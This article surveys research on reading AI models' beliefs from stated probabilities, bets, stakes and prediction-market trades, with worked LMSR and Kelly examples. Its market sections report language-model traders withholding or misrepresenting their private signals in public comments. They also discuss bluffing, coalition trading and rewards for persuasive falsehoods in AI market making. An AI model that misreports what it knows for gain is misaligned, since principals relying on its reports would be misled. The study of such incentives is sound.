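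The researchers then inferred each case's hidden number from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and did the same in reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Predictions for those models stayed accurate even in a framing and a domain that the researchers had left out when fitting the statistical model. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't improve the predictions, as it should have if models used one belief when stating probabilities and another when betting.

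The comparison between the inferred belief and a single stated probability matters most for choosing a mechanism. In the best models, the stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power (measured as improvement over chance) that the researchers could get from all the other answers together. Those other answers, including four bets, added less than a tenth. In weaker models, the stated probability was a noticeably poorer summary, so the extra questions helped more.

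These figures measure whether a stated probability puts cases in the right order. A model could do well on them and still act at the wrong threshold, so Smolin and Wilder also estimated the belief at which each model switched from refusal to action. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they plotted, switched close to the instructed thresholds in all three framings. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the wording, and often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet.

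A model might refuse a 4-to-1 bet even if it puts the probability of winning at 25%, above the 20% needed to break even, because it requires a higher probability before it will gamble. Anyone who inferred its belief from the refusal would wrongly conclude that it put the probability below 20%.

Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether this is irrational, and note that risk aversion could explain it. Suppose a model has 10 points and maximises the expected logarithm of its total, as a Kelly bettor does. It should then accept the 4-to-1 bet only if the probability is above about 24%. In the error-cost version, it should act at a lower probability, about 17%, because missing a case would lose it 4 of its 10 points. Risk aversion should therefore move the two thresholds in opposite directions, while a simple reluctance to gamble would raise only the betting threshold. A principal could use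 this difference to tell risk aversion from reluctance to gamble, but would have to give the model a definite bankroll, which the prompts in this experiment did not.

### Bets that contradict stated confidence

The main evidence that models' bets don't match their stated probabilities comes from Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models for their confidence on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Separately, they told the models the current market probability and asked them to bet up to $100. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated confidence on most questions.

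The models could mostly bet sensibly when they were given the probability. In a warm-up with a fair coin and a market price of 0.25 or 0.75, GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed perfect bets, and only Gemma 2 ever chose the wrong side. The bets on Metaculus questions were also fairly consistent. When the researchers changed the instructions from maximising expected money to maximising the expected logarithm of money, each model's choices of side before and after were about 90% correlated. The bets seem to reflect something stable that differs from the models' stated confidence.

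One likely reason is that the market price appeared only in the betting prompt. A sensible forecaster who learns that a crowd puts an event at 0.45 should take that into account, so the model's belief when it bets may differ from the one it reported earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because a forecaster who starts at 0.80 and moves part of the way towards 0.45 is still above the market price and should still bet on "yes", only with less money. Switching to "no" takes a new line of reasoning, which the prompt encouraged by telling the model to form its own estimate before betting. Smolin and Wilder found that separate lines of reasoning lead one model to different probabilities, which makes such reversals less surprising, especially when the first estimate was close to the price.

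The prompts also differed in their examples. The coin-toss prompt showed a sample bet on each side, while the published Metaculus prompt showed only a bet on "yes", which less capable models could easily copy.

The two papers also measured different things. Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate switching point for each type of question and tested whether models accepted more often when their stated probabilities were higher. Pal and colleagues compared each stated probability directly with the price. A model that overstated every probability by ten points would look coherent on the first measure but often wrong on the second.

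Pal and colleagues found better, though still imperfect, agreement in other experiments that ranked cases by confidence, which supports this explanation. In one, models could use a search tool if they were unsure of a trivia answer, and most used it more when their confidence was lower. In another, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A score of 1 meant that the model was always more likely to stand by answers in which it had more confidence. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

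How researchers measured confidence also made a difference. Instead of asking for a number, one of Pal and colleagues' methods used the probability that the model assigned to the single letter T or F. The model had no chance to reason first, although it could reason before betting. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that whether stated confidence or token probabilities look better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

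All seven models are old, and the newest were from the Gemini 2.5 generation. The experiment is still good evidence that a probability stated in one context may not predict a trade in another, particularly if the trader sees a price. It is weaker evidence that a model's bets contradict the belief it holds when betting. Showing the price in both prompts would test that directly.

### Reasoning, habit and wording

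Some of the mismatch comes from models' errors in working out which action a belief implies. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of past cases that contained enough information to calculate the true probability. The models stated a probability and separately made decisions at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. A consistent model should act at every threshold up to its belief and refuse at every one above it, so the threshold where it switches shows its belief to within about 0.1.

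GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had a single switching point in every case, but without reasoning it had one in only 82% to 90% of cases. When the researchers gave it the probability and asked only for the best action, it chose reliably with reasoning but correctly only 87% to 90% of the time without it. A principal who infers beliefs from trades made without reasoning would mistake some of these errors for changes of belief.

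A model's habit of answering can also override its beliefs. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. On very hard exam questions, the models almost never abstained, even at a penalty of 100. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 0.67, yet at penalties of 10 or more only 26% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. Its stated confidence was more informative than its decisions. When the researchers replaced those decisions with ones based on its stated confidence, using the 91% threshold or its equivalent for other penalties, its average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where abstaining scores 0.

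Models sometimes use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice. The second time, they added an option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its first-round confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence.

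They also raised or lowered the confidence of another model, Gemma 3 27B, by adding a pattern to its internal activations. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's confidence and its behaviour changed as a result.

Wording probably explains much of the difference between these results and Wang and colleagues'. Kumaran and colleagues later told models to abstain below a stated confidence level. Instructions that worked for GPT-4o barely affected Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases and found one that made Gemma abstain every time when the required confidence was 100%. Even trivial features of a prompt can affect a choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found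 that models in simple games were less likely to pick the best action when it was labeled "B" instead of "A", and that writing the model's own belief into the prompt partly corrected this.

Stated confidence is also linked to action in a way that doesn't depend on its accuracy. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, it helped to predict abstention in all four models analysed, beyond what token probabilities predicted, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) draws a similar conclusion. For a principal who wants the model's belief, this is a point in favour of asking, because even a poorly calibrated answer can help to predict what the model will do.

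### Training one without the other

Sun and colleagues tested whether rewarding a model for honest probabilities also makes its decisions match them. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to forecast severe hail and decide whether to issue a warning. They measured how much worse its decisions were than the best possible ones, as a fraction of the largest possible loss. They also measured how much would be lost by acting on its stated probabilities.

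Training on probabilities alone reduced the loss that would result from acting on the model's stated probabilities by 0.125. When the model made its decisions in a separate conversation, the improvement mostly did not carry over, and the loss from those decisions fell by only 0.024. When the model could see its stated probabilities while deciding, the loss fell by 0.111.

Training on decisions alone had the opposite effect. The loss from the model's actual decisions fell by 0.184, while the loss from acting on its stated probabilities fell by only 0.020. Training a model to trade could therefore produce one that trades well but can't accurately report its beliefs. Training on a mix of the two tasks improved both, and the overall pattern was similar for a small Llama model.

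Letting a model see its reported probability when it bets is a good way to improve its decisions, but the bet is then no longer an independent check on the report. Eliciting the report and the bet in separate conversations keeps the check independent, though some disagreements between them will be only noise.

### Stake sizes as a measure of confidence

A yes-or-no bet at fixed odds gives very little information, but the size of a stake can give more. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this with an invented currency called LLMCoin. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others predicted which answers would be correct. In the control runs, the predictors only said yes or no. In the betting runs, they started with a million LLMCoin and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions.

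Predictions were correct 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without, but with so few runs the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089). Accuracy rose 12.0 percentage points between the first and last rounds with betting and 2.9 without, but the betting runs started about 4 points lower.

Larger stakes went with more accurate predictions:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
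|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The pattern is strong, but some of it may have little to do with confidence in particular answers. Four of the six answering models were right at least 90% of the time, while the other two were right 22% and 38% of the time, so a predictor could produce much of the pattern just by staking more on the four strong models.

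Large bets may also have been more accurate because they tended to come in later rounds. Each round had 150 bets, and their total couldn't exceed the bankroll. This limited the average stake to about 6,700 coins in the first round, but by the last round the average bankroll had grown enough to allow about 29,000. Over the same period, accuracy rose from 75% to 87% as the predictors saw more results. Large bets would therefore have been more accurate than small ones even if the predictors had staked the same amount on every prediction within a round.

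The stakes also don't translate easily into probabilities. A Kelly bettor placing a single even-odds bet stakes a fraction 2*p* − 1 of its bankroll, so a stake of 40,000 out of a million would imply a belief of 0.52, but bets of that size almost always won. The Kelly formula fits poorly because each stake was capped and many bets were placed at once, and the principal has no other formula to use. At best, the stakes ranked the predictions by certainty.

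Simply asking the predictors how confident they were might well have been as informative as having them bet. In Todasco's control runs, the predictors answered only yes or no, so the experiment shows that a stake is more informative than a one-word answer but doesn't compare stakes with stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that a capable model's stated probability would contain most of the same information, already on a usable scale. Settling this would take a third set of runs in which the predictors give a probability for each answer. Researchers could then compare those probabilities with stakes from the same round, separately for each answering model.

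## Market scoring rules: paying for moving a shared price

Stakes like those in Todasco's experiment are hard to turn into probabilities. A market scoring rule avoids this problem because each trader sets a new price, which is a probability.

The economist Robin Hanson designed market scoring rules to combine two older methods, scoring rules and betting markets. Scoring rules work well with one forecaster, but a principal who scores ten forecasters separately gets ten probabilities and still has to combine them. A betting market produces a single price, but it needs people willing to take both sides of a bet. In theory, rational traders who start from the same assumptions and only want money should refuse to bet with each other, since anyone offering a bet probably knows something. Hanson (2003) argued in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that market scoring rules avoid both problems.

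### The payment and the price

The principal posts a starting probability, and any trader can replace the current probability with a new one. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the probability it set minus the score of the one it replaced.

The trader can't change the old price, so subtracting that price's score affects how much the trader earns but not which new price is best. If the scoring rule is proper, a trader who trades only once does best by setting the price to its own belief, so the payment is belief-tracking for a single trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, adds that a trader can guarantee itself a payment of zero by leaving the price alone, and expects to gain by moving the price to its belief whenever the two differ.

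Most of the principal's payments to traders cancel out. If one trader moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 and another then moves it to 0.6, the principal pays the first trader the score of 0.7 and collects the same amount from the second. The total cost is the score of 0.6 minus the score of 0.5, the same as if one trader had made the whole move.

The most common version is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which multiplies the log score by a number *b* that the principal chooses. In practice, traders buy shares from an automated market maker. A "yes" share pays 1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays 1 if it doesn't. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the cost function. When traders hold *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares in total,

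*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)),

and a trade costs whatever it adds to *C*. The price of a "yes" share is the rate at which *C* rises as traders buy more of them:

price of "yes" = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

Suppose *b* is 100, nobody has traded yet, and the price is 0.5. A model that believes the event has a 0.70 probability buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 0.7. This takes 100 ln(0.7/0.3), or about 84.7 shares, and costs 51.1. If the event happens, the shares pay 84.7 and the model gains 33.6. If not, it loses the 51.1. Its expected gain is 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1, or about 8.2. Stopping earlier or going further is worse:

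| New price | Shares bought | Gain if "yes" | Loss if "no" | Expected gain at a belief of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40.5 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.7 | 84.7 | 33.6 | 51.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 138.6 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 219.7 | 58.8 | 160.9 | −7.1 |

The principal loses the most when traders push the price of the true outcome to 1. With two outcomes and a starting price of 0.5, the maximum loss is *b* ln 2, or 69.3 in this example, however many traders take part. A larger *b* increases the reward for information, but traders must risk more money to move the price. Chen and Pennock describe choosing *b* as more art than science.

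Hanson preferred the log score because a bet on a conditional claim doesn't change the price of its condition. Under the LMSR, for example, a bet on "an attacker exploits the bug, if there is one" leaves the price of "the program has a bug" unchanged. Hanson proves that with three or more outcomes, no other market scoring rule has this property.

### Why a second copy earns nothing

Suppose a second copy of the model has the same evidence and the same belief of 0.7. The price is already 0.7, so the copy does best by leaving it alone and earning zero. It would lose 2.8 on average by moving the price to 0.8. If the principal had instead asked both copies for direct reports and paid each for its improvement in log score over 0.5, each copy would have expected to earn 8.2. With a hundred copies, the principal would have expected to pay 823 in total for the same information.

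This helps when a principal can't tell which participants are copies. But it leaves the principal unsure whether a trader that keeps the price at 0.7 agrees with it or knows nothing about the question. The second copy also won't correct the price if it shares the first copy's error.

A second trader with independent evidence can still profit. Suppose each trader runs a different test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and both tests indicate "yes". The first trader moves the price to 0.7. The second combines the two results and moves it to about 0.84, for an expected gain of 5.7. To combine them correctly, it has to know that the first trader's evidence was independent of its own. A copy of the first trader that had seen the same test result, but mistook the first trade for independent confirmation, would also move the price to about 0.84 and would lose 6.6 on average.

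What the traders know therefore determines who earns the most. With *b* at 100 and both traders honest, the expected profits before either sees its evidence are:

| What the two traders know | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| The same test result, right 70% of the time | 8.2 | 0 |
| Separate test results, each right 70% of the time | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| One fair coin each, in a market on both landing heads | 21.6 | 34.7 |

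In the first two cases, traders earn more by trading early. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, note that traders who all have the same information race to trade first. In the coin market, traders earn more by waiting, because information about one coin is worth more to someone who already knows about the other.

### Bluffing and delay

Honest reporting is guaranteed to be best only for a trader who trades once or ignores later rounds, because the proof covers one trade at a time. A trader who moves the price twice earns the sum of two score differences, and the second depends on the price other traders leave before the second move. If the first move influences that price, the trader can give up some profit on the first move to make the second more profitable.

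In the coin market from *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, by Chen, Reeves and colleagues, Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. The price starts at 0.25, the chance that both coins land heads. To keep the payments finite, we assume that prices must stay between 0.01 and 0.99.

Alice sees tails, so she knows the answer is "no". If she honestly moves the price to 0.01, she gains 27.8 and trading ends. If she instead moves it to 0.5, as though she had seen heads, she loses 40.5. But half the time Bob has heads, believes her and moves the price to 0.99. Alice then moves it to 0.01 and gains 459.5. Bluffing earns her about 189 on average, nearly seven times as much as trading honestly.

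All of the extra money comes from Bob, who loses 391 when he has heads. The principal pays out 27.8 in total whether or not Alice bluffs.

Bob wouldn't keep trusting Alice if he understood this. Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium in a version where Alice's first move must either be honest or imitate heads. With fair coins, Alice imitates heads a third of the time when she has tails, and Bob, if he has heads, moves the price to 0.75 instead of 1. Alice's last trade still corrects the price, because she has no later trade to profit from, but her imitation harms anyone who relies on the price before then.

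Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' information is related. *Gaming Prediction Markets*, by Chen and colleagues, gives the example of a market on whether a batch of products was made with poor materials, in which each customer knows whether their own product broke. Given the quality of the materials, the products break independently of one another. In markets like this, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity. In an election market where each voter knows only their own vote, and the votes are independent, immediate honesty generally isn't an equilibrium, and if trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades.

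Both cases can arise with AI traders. Copies that each run a different noisy test on the same program are like the customers, so they should trade immediately. If the market is on whether every module is sound, copies that each review a different module are like the voters and have a reason to wait or mislead.

Chen and colleagues propose shrinking *b* over time, so that a late correction pays less than an early one. They prove that the price then converges exponentially to the value implied by all the information combined. With AI systems, the principal can more simply let each copy trade once and then end its run. This stops helping if training rewards copies for their combined profit, because they would then trade as a coalition.

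It also fails if a trader can profit elsewhere. Chen and Pennock describe a model by Dimitrov and Sami in which Alice trades in one market partly to mislead Bob. Bob watches her trade and then trades in a second market, where Alice can then profit by correcting his price.

Laboratory experiments with people partly support the theory. According to Chen and Pennock, Jain and Sami found more manipulation with independent signals than with signals like the customers', but only when the experimenters fixed the trading order. When people chose when to trade, the difference disappeared, and prices reflected the available information less well.

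### When prices still reach the pooled information

Even if traders bluff along the way, the price may end up reflecting all their information combined. The economist Michael Ostrovsky found the condition for this and called it separability.

Alice and Bob each see a different fair coin flip, and a share pays 1 if the coins match. Whatever each of them sees, they put the chance of a match at 0.5. If the price starts at 0.5, neither has a reason to move it, even though together they know whether the coins match. A share is non-separable if, for some prior probabilities and some price, every trader's expected value equals the price whatever the traders see, while the share's true value remains uncertain. Otherwise, it is separable, and at any price, as long as the value is uncertain, some trader has information that could let it profit by moving the price.

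Ostrovsky proved that with a separable share and any strictly proper scoring rule, the price converges to the value implied by everyone's information in every equilibrium. This holds for any starting price and however much traders care about later rounds. If the share isn't separable, then for some prior there is an equilibrium in which the price doesn't converge to that value. A share that pays in exactly one combination of signals is always separable, so the market on two heads converges even though traders bluff.

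The theorem assumes unlimited rounds of trading and fully rational traders. Chen and Pennock also point out that it describes what happens in any equilibrium but doesn't prove that one exists. For a principal, the rationality assumption is the most doubtful part, because traders must work out what others know from the prices those others set.

### Markets of AI traders with private signals

Galanis tested whether language models can do this. Each market asked whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three facts, each with a 50% chance of being true, such as whether sales in a particular country had passed 1 million. Three models traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. Each model began with £1,000, and *b* was 100. The prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so that arithmetic errors wouldn't dominate the results.

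Galanis used four information structures. In the first three, each trader saw one fact. In the fourth, each saw the two facts assigned to the other traders. The shares were separable in all four, and three honest trades by rational traders would have been enough to reach the right answer.

| Structure | The answer is "yes" if | True facts | Prices after three honest trades | Median probability on the correct answer |
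|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are true | all three | 0.75, 1, 1 | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three facts are true | first two | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | almost 1 |
| Hard | all three facts are true | all three | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two facts are true | all three | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

The very hard structure requires traders to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first trader sees that facts two and three are true but doesn't know whether fact one is, so it sets the price at 0.5. It would have set the price at 0 if both facts it saw had been false, so everyone learns that fact two or fact three is true. The second trader sees that facts one and three are true and leaves the price at 0.5. If fact three had been false, the second trader would have deduced that fact two was true, known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. The third trader, which sees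 that facts one and two are true, can therefore deduce that fact three is also true and that the answer is "no".

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. The models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognise it while trading. People also do badly on problems like this, and most reason no more than two steps about what others know.

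Some markets in the first wave priced the wrong answer at almost 1. Across all 1,772 markets in that wave, the median squared error was 0.007, but the mean was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.5 would give. In the easier structures, a principal who relied on a single market would usually have got a good answer, but with a substantial risk of a confidently wrong one.

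The first wave, in January 2026, used eight models, from the small open model gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three teams each had three copies of one model, and a fourth was mixed. The table shows the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the truth.

| Structure | Four most capable teams in January | Frontier teams in April |
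|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the very hard structure, better models mainly replaced confident errors with prices near 0.5. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of these markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer and 37.6% ended near 0.5. For the April teams, the figures were 10.4% and 66.0%. A price of 0.5 does less damage than a confident error, but the principal could have assumed 0.5 without running a market. Stronger models released since then may handle the extra step of reasoning.

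*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with identical copies of some models on a different task. The study put 20 copies of one model in a market for an asset whose correct price, 14, followed from public information. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o stayed close to that price, while copies of GPT-3.5 produced a bubble. These traders did not need to infer each other's private information, which is where Galanis's traders struggled.

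In the first wave, greater variation in capability within a team reduced the error in the worst markets but had no clear effect on typical ones. The comparison between identical and mixed teams is less informative than it looks, because only four of the twelve teams were mixed and members that differ in capability may still make similar mistakes.

### Strategy, messages and profits

Galanis told some traders to maximise their profit in the current round and others to maximise it over all rounds. The facts were independent of each other, like the votes in the election example, so the second instruction should change how a model trades if it can plan. The instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy. Theory also predicts no effect on the final price, because the shares were separable, so the models' behaviour is better evidence of whether they can plan than the prices are.

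Every trader wrote private justifications that it could read later, and traders in some markets could also post public comments. The private justifications averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each public comment revealed the trader's signal truthfully, withheld it or stated the opposite. Models withheld or misrepresented their signals more often in the harder structures. The strategic instruction made no clear difference, even though a trader who cares only about the current round has nothing to gain from hiding its signal.

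The timing of the comments also suggests that the models weren't planning. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and models became more candid in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the prompt said that the market would last nine. A planner would have become more candid after its own last trade, when revealing its signal could no longer reduce its payoff, but the first and second traders did this little or not at all. The models had some secretive habits but didn't use them as part of a plan, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a model capable of planning would trade honestly.

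Allowing comments had no detectable effect on accuracy either, even though three truthful comments would have revealed the answer in every market. In a further 1,728 markets, Galanis gave the models a summary of the first wave's results, including the finding that comments didn't affect accuracy. Prices didn't become more accurate, and the models withheld or misrepresented their signals more.

Traders in the first wave lost an average of £46 each, whereas honest and rational traders would have gained £25. Each payment depends on the difference in log score between successive prices, so the intermediate scores cancel when a market's payments are added together. A combined loss therefore means that final prices scored worse on average than starting prices. The typical market still ended closer to the truth than it began, so the losses came from a minority of markets that went badly wrong. The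 first trader lost an estimated £58 on average and the second £100, while the third gained £20.

More capable models earned more, but mainly at the expense of weaker ones. Galanis measured capability with an index on which the first-wave models scored between 7 and 46. Each extra point on a trader's own score was associated with about £14 more profit, and each extra point on the team's average with about £11 less. In a team of three copies of the same model, the two scores rise together, so an extra point was associated with only about £3 more profit per copy. Comparisons of models by trading profit therefore partly reflect who each model traded against.

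If the principal controls all the traders, it can skip the market and put all three facts in one model's context. The market is useful when the principal can't gather the information this way, for instance because the traders belong to different companies or have too much material to fit in one context.

### Market making between two models

These markets all need an outcome, but for some questions, checking the answer may be difficult. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a form of market making for such questions in 2020. One model, the market maker, states a probability. A second model, the trader, earns a reward based on how far its argument moves that probability. The market maker then updates its estimate, and the process repeats until new arguments no longer change the estimate. The final probability is meant to account for anything the trader could say. Because the reward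 covers one argument at a time, the trader has no incentive to plan a deception over several rounds.

This trader is rewarded for moving the price in either direction, whereas a trader in Hanson's market scoring rule loses money if it moves the price away from the truth. A persuasive falsehood can therefore earn the trader as much reward as a good argument, so the reward doesn't track the trader's beliefs. The method depends on the market maker discounting bad arguments, perhaps after the trader attacks them in a later round.

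*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the same model played both market maker and trader. The market maker gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability, and the trader argued for the largest possible change. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The study ran this on 16 models and five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, then compared the accuracy of the market maker's final answer with that of its first.

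Accuracy usually rose. On each question set, the Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, and most of the other models gained much less. Qwen 8B gained about 14 points on average, while GPT-4.1 gained less than one. The largest single gain was 20 points, for Qwen 14B on questions about justice. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, including four of the five question sets for each of OpenAI's two open models. The researchers also report up to 8% higher accuracy than with debate, in which models argue opposing sides.

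These results are weak evidence that the incentive works. The researchers didn't train either role, so the trader's "reward" was only an instruction in the prompt. The market maker also got up to nine more attempts than the first answer used for comparison. Asking the same model to reconsider several times without a trader would show how much of the gain came from the arguments. The stopping rule is also loose, since a probability that rises from 0.45 to 0.64 over three judgments counts as settled even though the favoured answer has changed.

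Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith from both roles and didn't test deceptive traders. They also measured accuracy, so a market maker that started with a wrong belief and adopted a better one would look the same as one that concealed the right answer from the start. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what the market maker believed before the first argument.

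## Betting a bankroll against market prices

Under a market scoring rule, a trader chooses where to leave the price. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, buyers and sellers post offers, and a small trader takes the best one available and decides how much to buy. The principal has to infer the trader's belief from which side it took and how much it staked.

### What a fixed stake reveals

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens, and each trader must spend exactly one dollar on either "yes" or "no". A model that assigns the event a probability of 0.51 and one that assigns it 0.99 both buy "yes". Both get two dollars if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the principal can't tell from their profits which model assigned which probability.

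Fixed-stake profit is therefore not a strictly proper score. If a program places the bet according to the model's reported probability, an honest report maximizes expected profit, but so does every other report on the same side of the price. For example, if the price is below 0.51, a model that believes 0.51 can report 0.99 without lowering its expected profit.

Letting the model choose its stake doesn't reveal how confident it is if it simply maximizes expected profit. At a price of $0.50 and a belief of 0.51, each dollar staked returns $1.02 on average, so the model should stake everything it has, just as it would at a belief of 0.99. Setting the stake in proportion to stated confidence has a similar flaw, because the model should claim to be certain whenever its expected profit is positive. Under a market scoring rule, each share costs more than the last, so the trader stops buying when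 the price reaches its belief. When the price is fixed, only the trader's attitude to risk can keep it from staking everything.

### How Kelly betting pays the log score

A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of its bankroll, which makes losing everything infinitely bad. If its belief *p* is higher than the price *q*, the bettor stakes a fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of its bankroll on "yes". With a belief of 0.7 and a price of 0.5, that is 40%. A bankroll of 100 dollars then becomes 140 if the event happens and 60 if it doesn't.

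Those two results are 100 × 0.7/0.5 and 100 × 0.3/0.5. In general, each bet multiplies a Kelly bettor's wealth by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the price of that outcome. Taking logarithms gives

change in log wealth = ln(bettor's probability for the outcome) − ln(price of the outcome).

This is the bettor's log score minus the market's. The log score is strictly proper, so a bettor who wants log wealth does best by staking according to its real belief. For a bettor who believes 0.7 when the price is 0.5:

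| Stake | Belief the stake implies | Expected change in money | Expected change in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | +8% | +0.061 |
| 40% | 0.7 | +16% | +0.082 |
| 60% | 0.8 | +24% | +0.054 |
| 80% | 0.9 | +32% | −0.071 |
| 100% | 1.0 | +40% | minus infinity |

The last column repeats the expected gains from the LMSR example, divided by 100, because both payments are differences in log score. The money column keeps rising with the stake, so a model that maximizes expected profit would stake everything. A bettor who wins 70 of 100 such bets multiplies its bankroll by about 3,700 if it stakes 40% of it on each bet, but loses more than 99.9% of it if it stakes 80%.

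A principal who knows that a trader follows Kelly's formula can calculate the trader's belief from the price and the stake. The belief is the price *q* plus the staked fraction of the bankroll times (1 − *q*), so a 10% stake at a price of 0.80 implies a belief of 0.82.

That inference fails if the trader bets more cautiously than the formula prescribes. Many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that such a bettor behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between the cautious bettor's and the market's. A principal therefore can't tell from the stake alone whether the trader is cautious or holds a belief closer to the market's.

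Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example from their trading system, Raven-Agent, in *Beyond Forecasting*. In March 2026, Raven-Agent put the probability that oil would stay below $100 for the rest of the month at 0.82, when the market price was 0.346. The full Kelly stake was 72.5% of the bankroll, but Raven-Agent suggested a quarter of that, 18.1%. An observer who assumed full Kelly betting would have inferred a belief of 0.46 from the smaller stake.

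Limits on stakes can also make bettors with different beliefs place the same bet. In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues stopped models from putting more than 15% of their account into one market. At a price of 0.60, a Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.9 would want to stake 75% of its account, but the limit would hold it to 15%, the same stake as any other Kelly bettor with a belief above 0.66.

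### When money flows to accurate traders

Beygelzimer and colleagues also show that if everyone in a market is a Kelly bettor, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose two traders have equal bankrolls and believe 0.8 and 0.4, so the price is 0.6. If the event happens, the first trader's wealth grows by a third and the second's shrinks by a third. The first now has two-thirds of the money, and if both hold the same beliefs about the next event, its price will be 0.67. Bayes' rule would update the weights on two experts' forecasts in exactly the same way.

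This limits how much worse the market price can score than the best trader. The traders only pass money among themselves, so a trader that starts with a tenth of the money can multiply its share by at most ten. Its total log score can therefore exceed the market's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, no matter how many events they bet on.

In a 2006 paper, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that this selection can work without Kelly bettors. If traders can bet on every possible outcome and are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs survive in the long run, whatever their attitude to risk. If some bets are unavailable, traders with accurate beliefs can lose out to others.

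Selection takes many bets, though, and until it takes effect, the price depends on how money is divided among the traders. If nine of ten equally funded traders are copies with the same belief, that belief has 90% of the weight in the opening price.

### Why an accurate forecaster can lose money

Most tests of AI traders use staking rules other than Kelly's. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, asked which rules reliably turn better forecasts into profit. For a yes-or-no event, one such rule is to buy 2(*p* − *q*) "yes" shares, or "no" shares if that number is negative. If the true probability is *t*, the expected profit before trading costs is

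2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*) = [(*q* − *t*)² − (*p* − *t*)²] + (*p* − *q*)².

The bracketed part is the forecaster's advantage over the price in expected Brier score. The last term, the squared distance between the forecast and the price, is never negative, so a forecaster who beats the price always has a positive expected profit.

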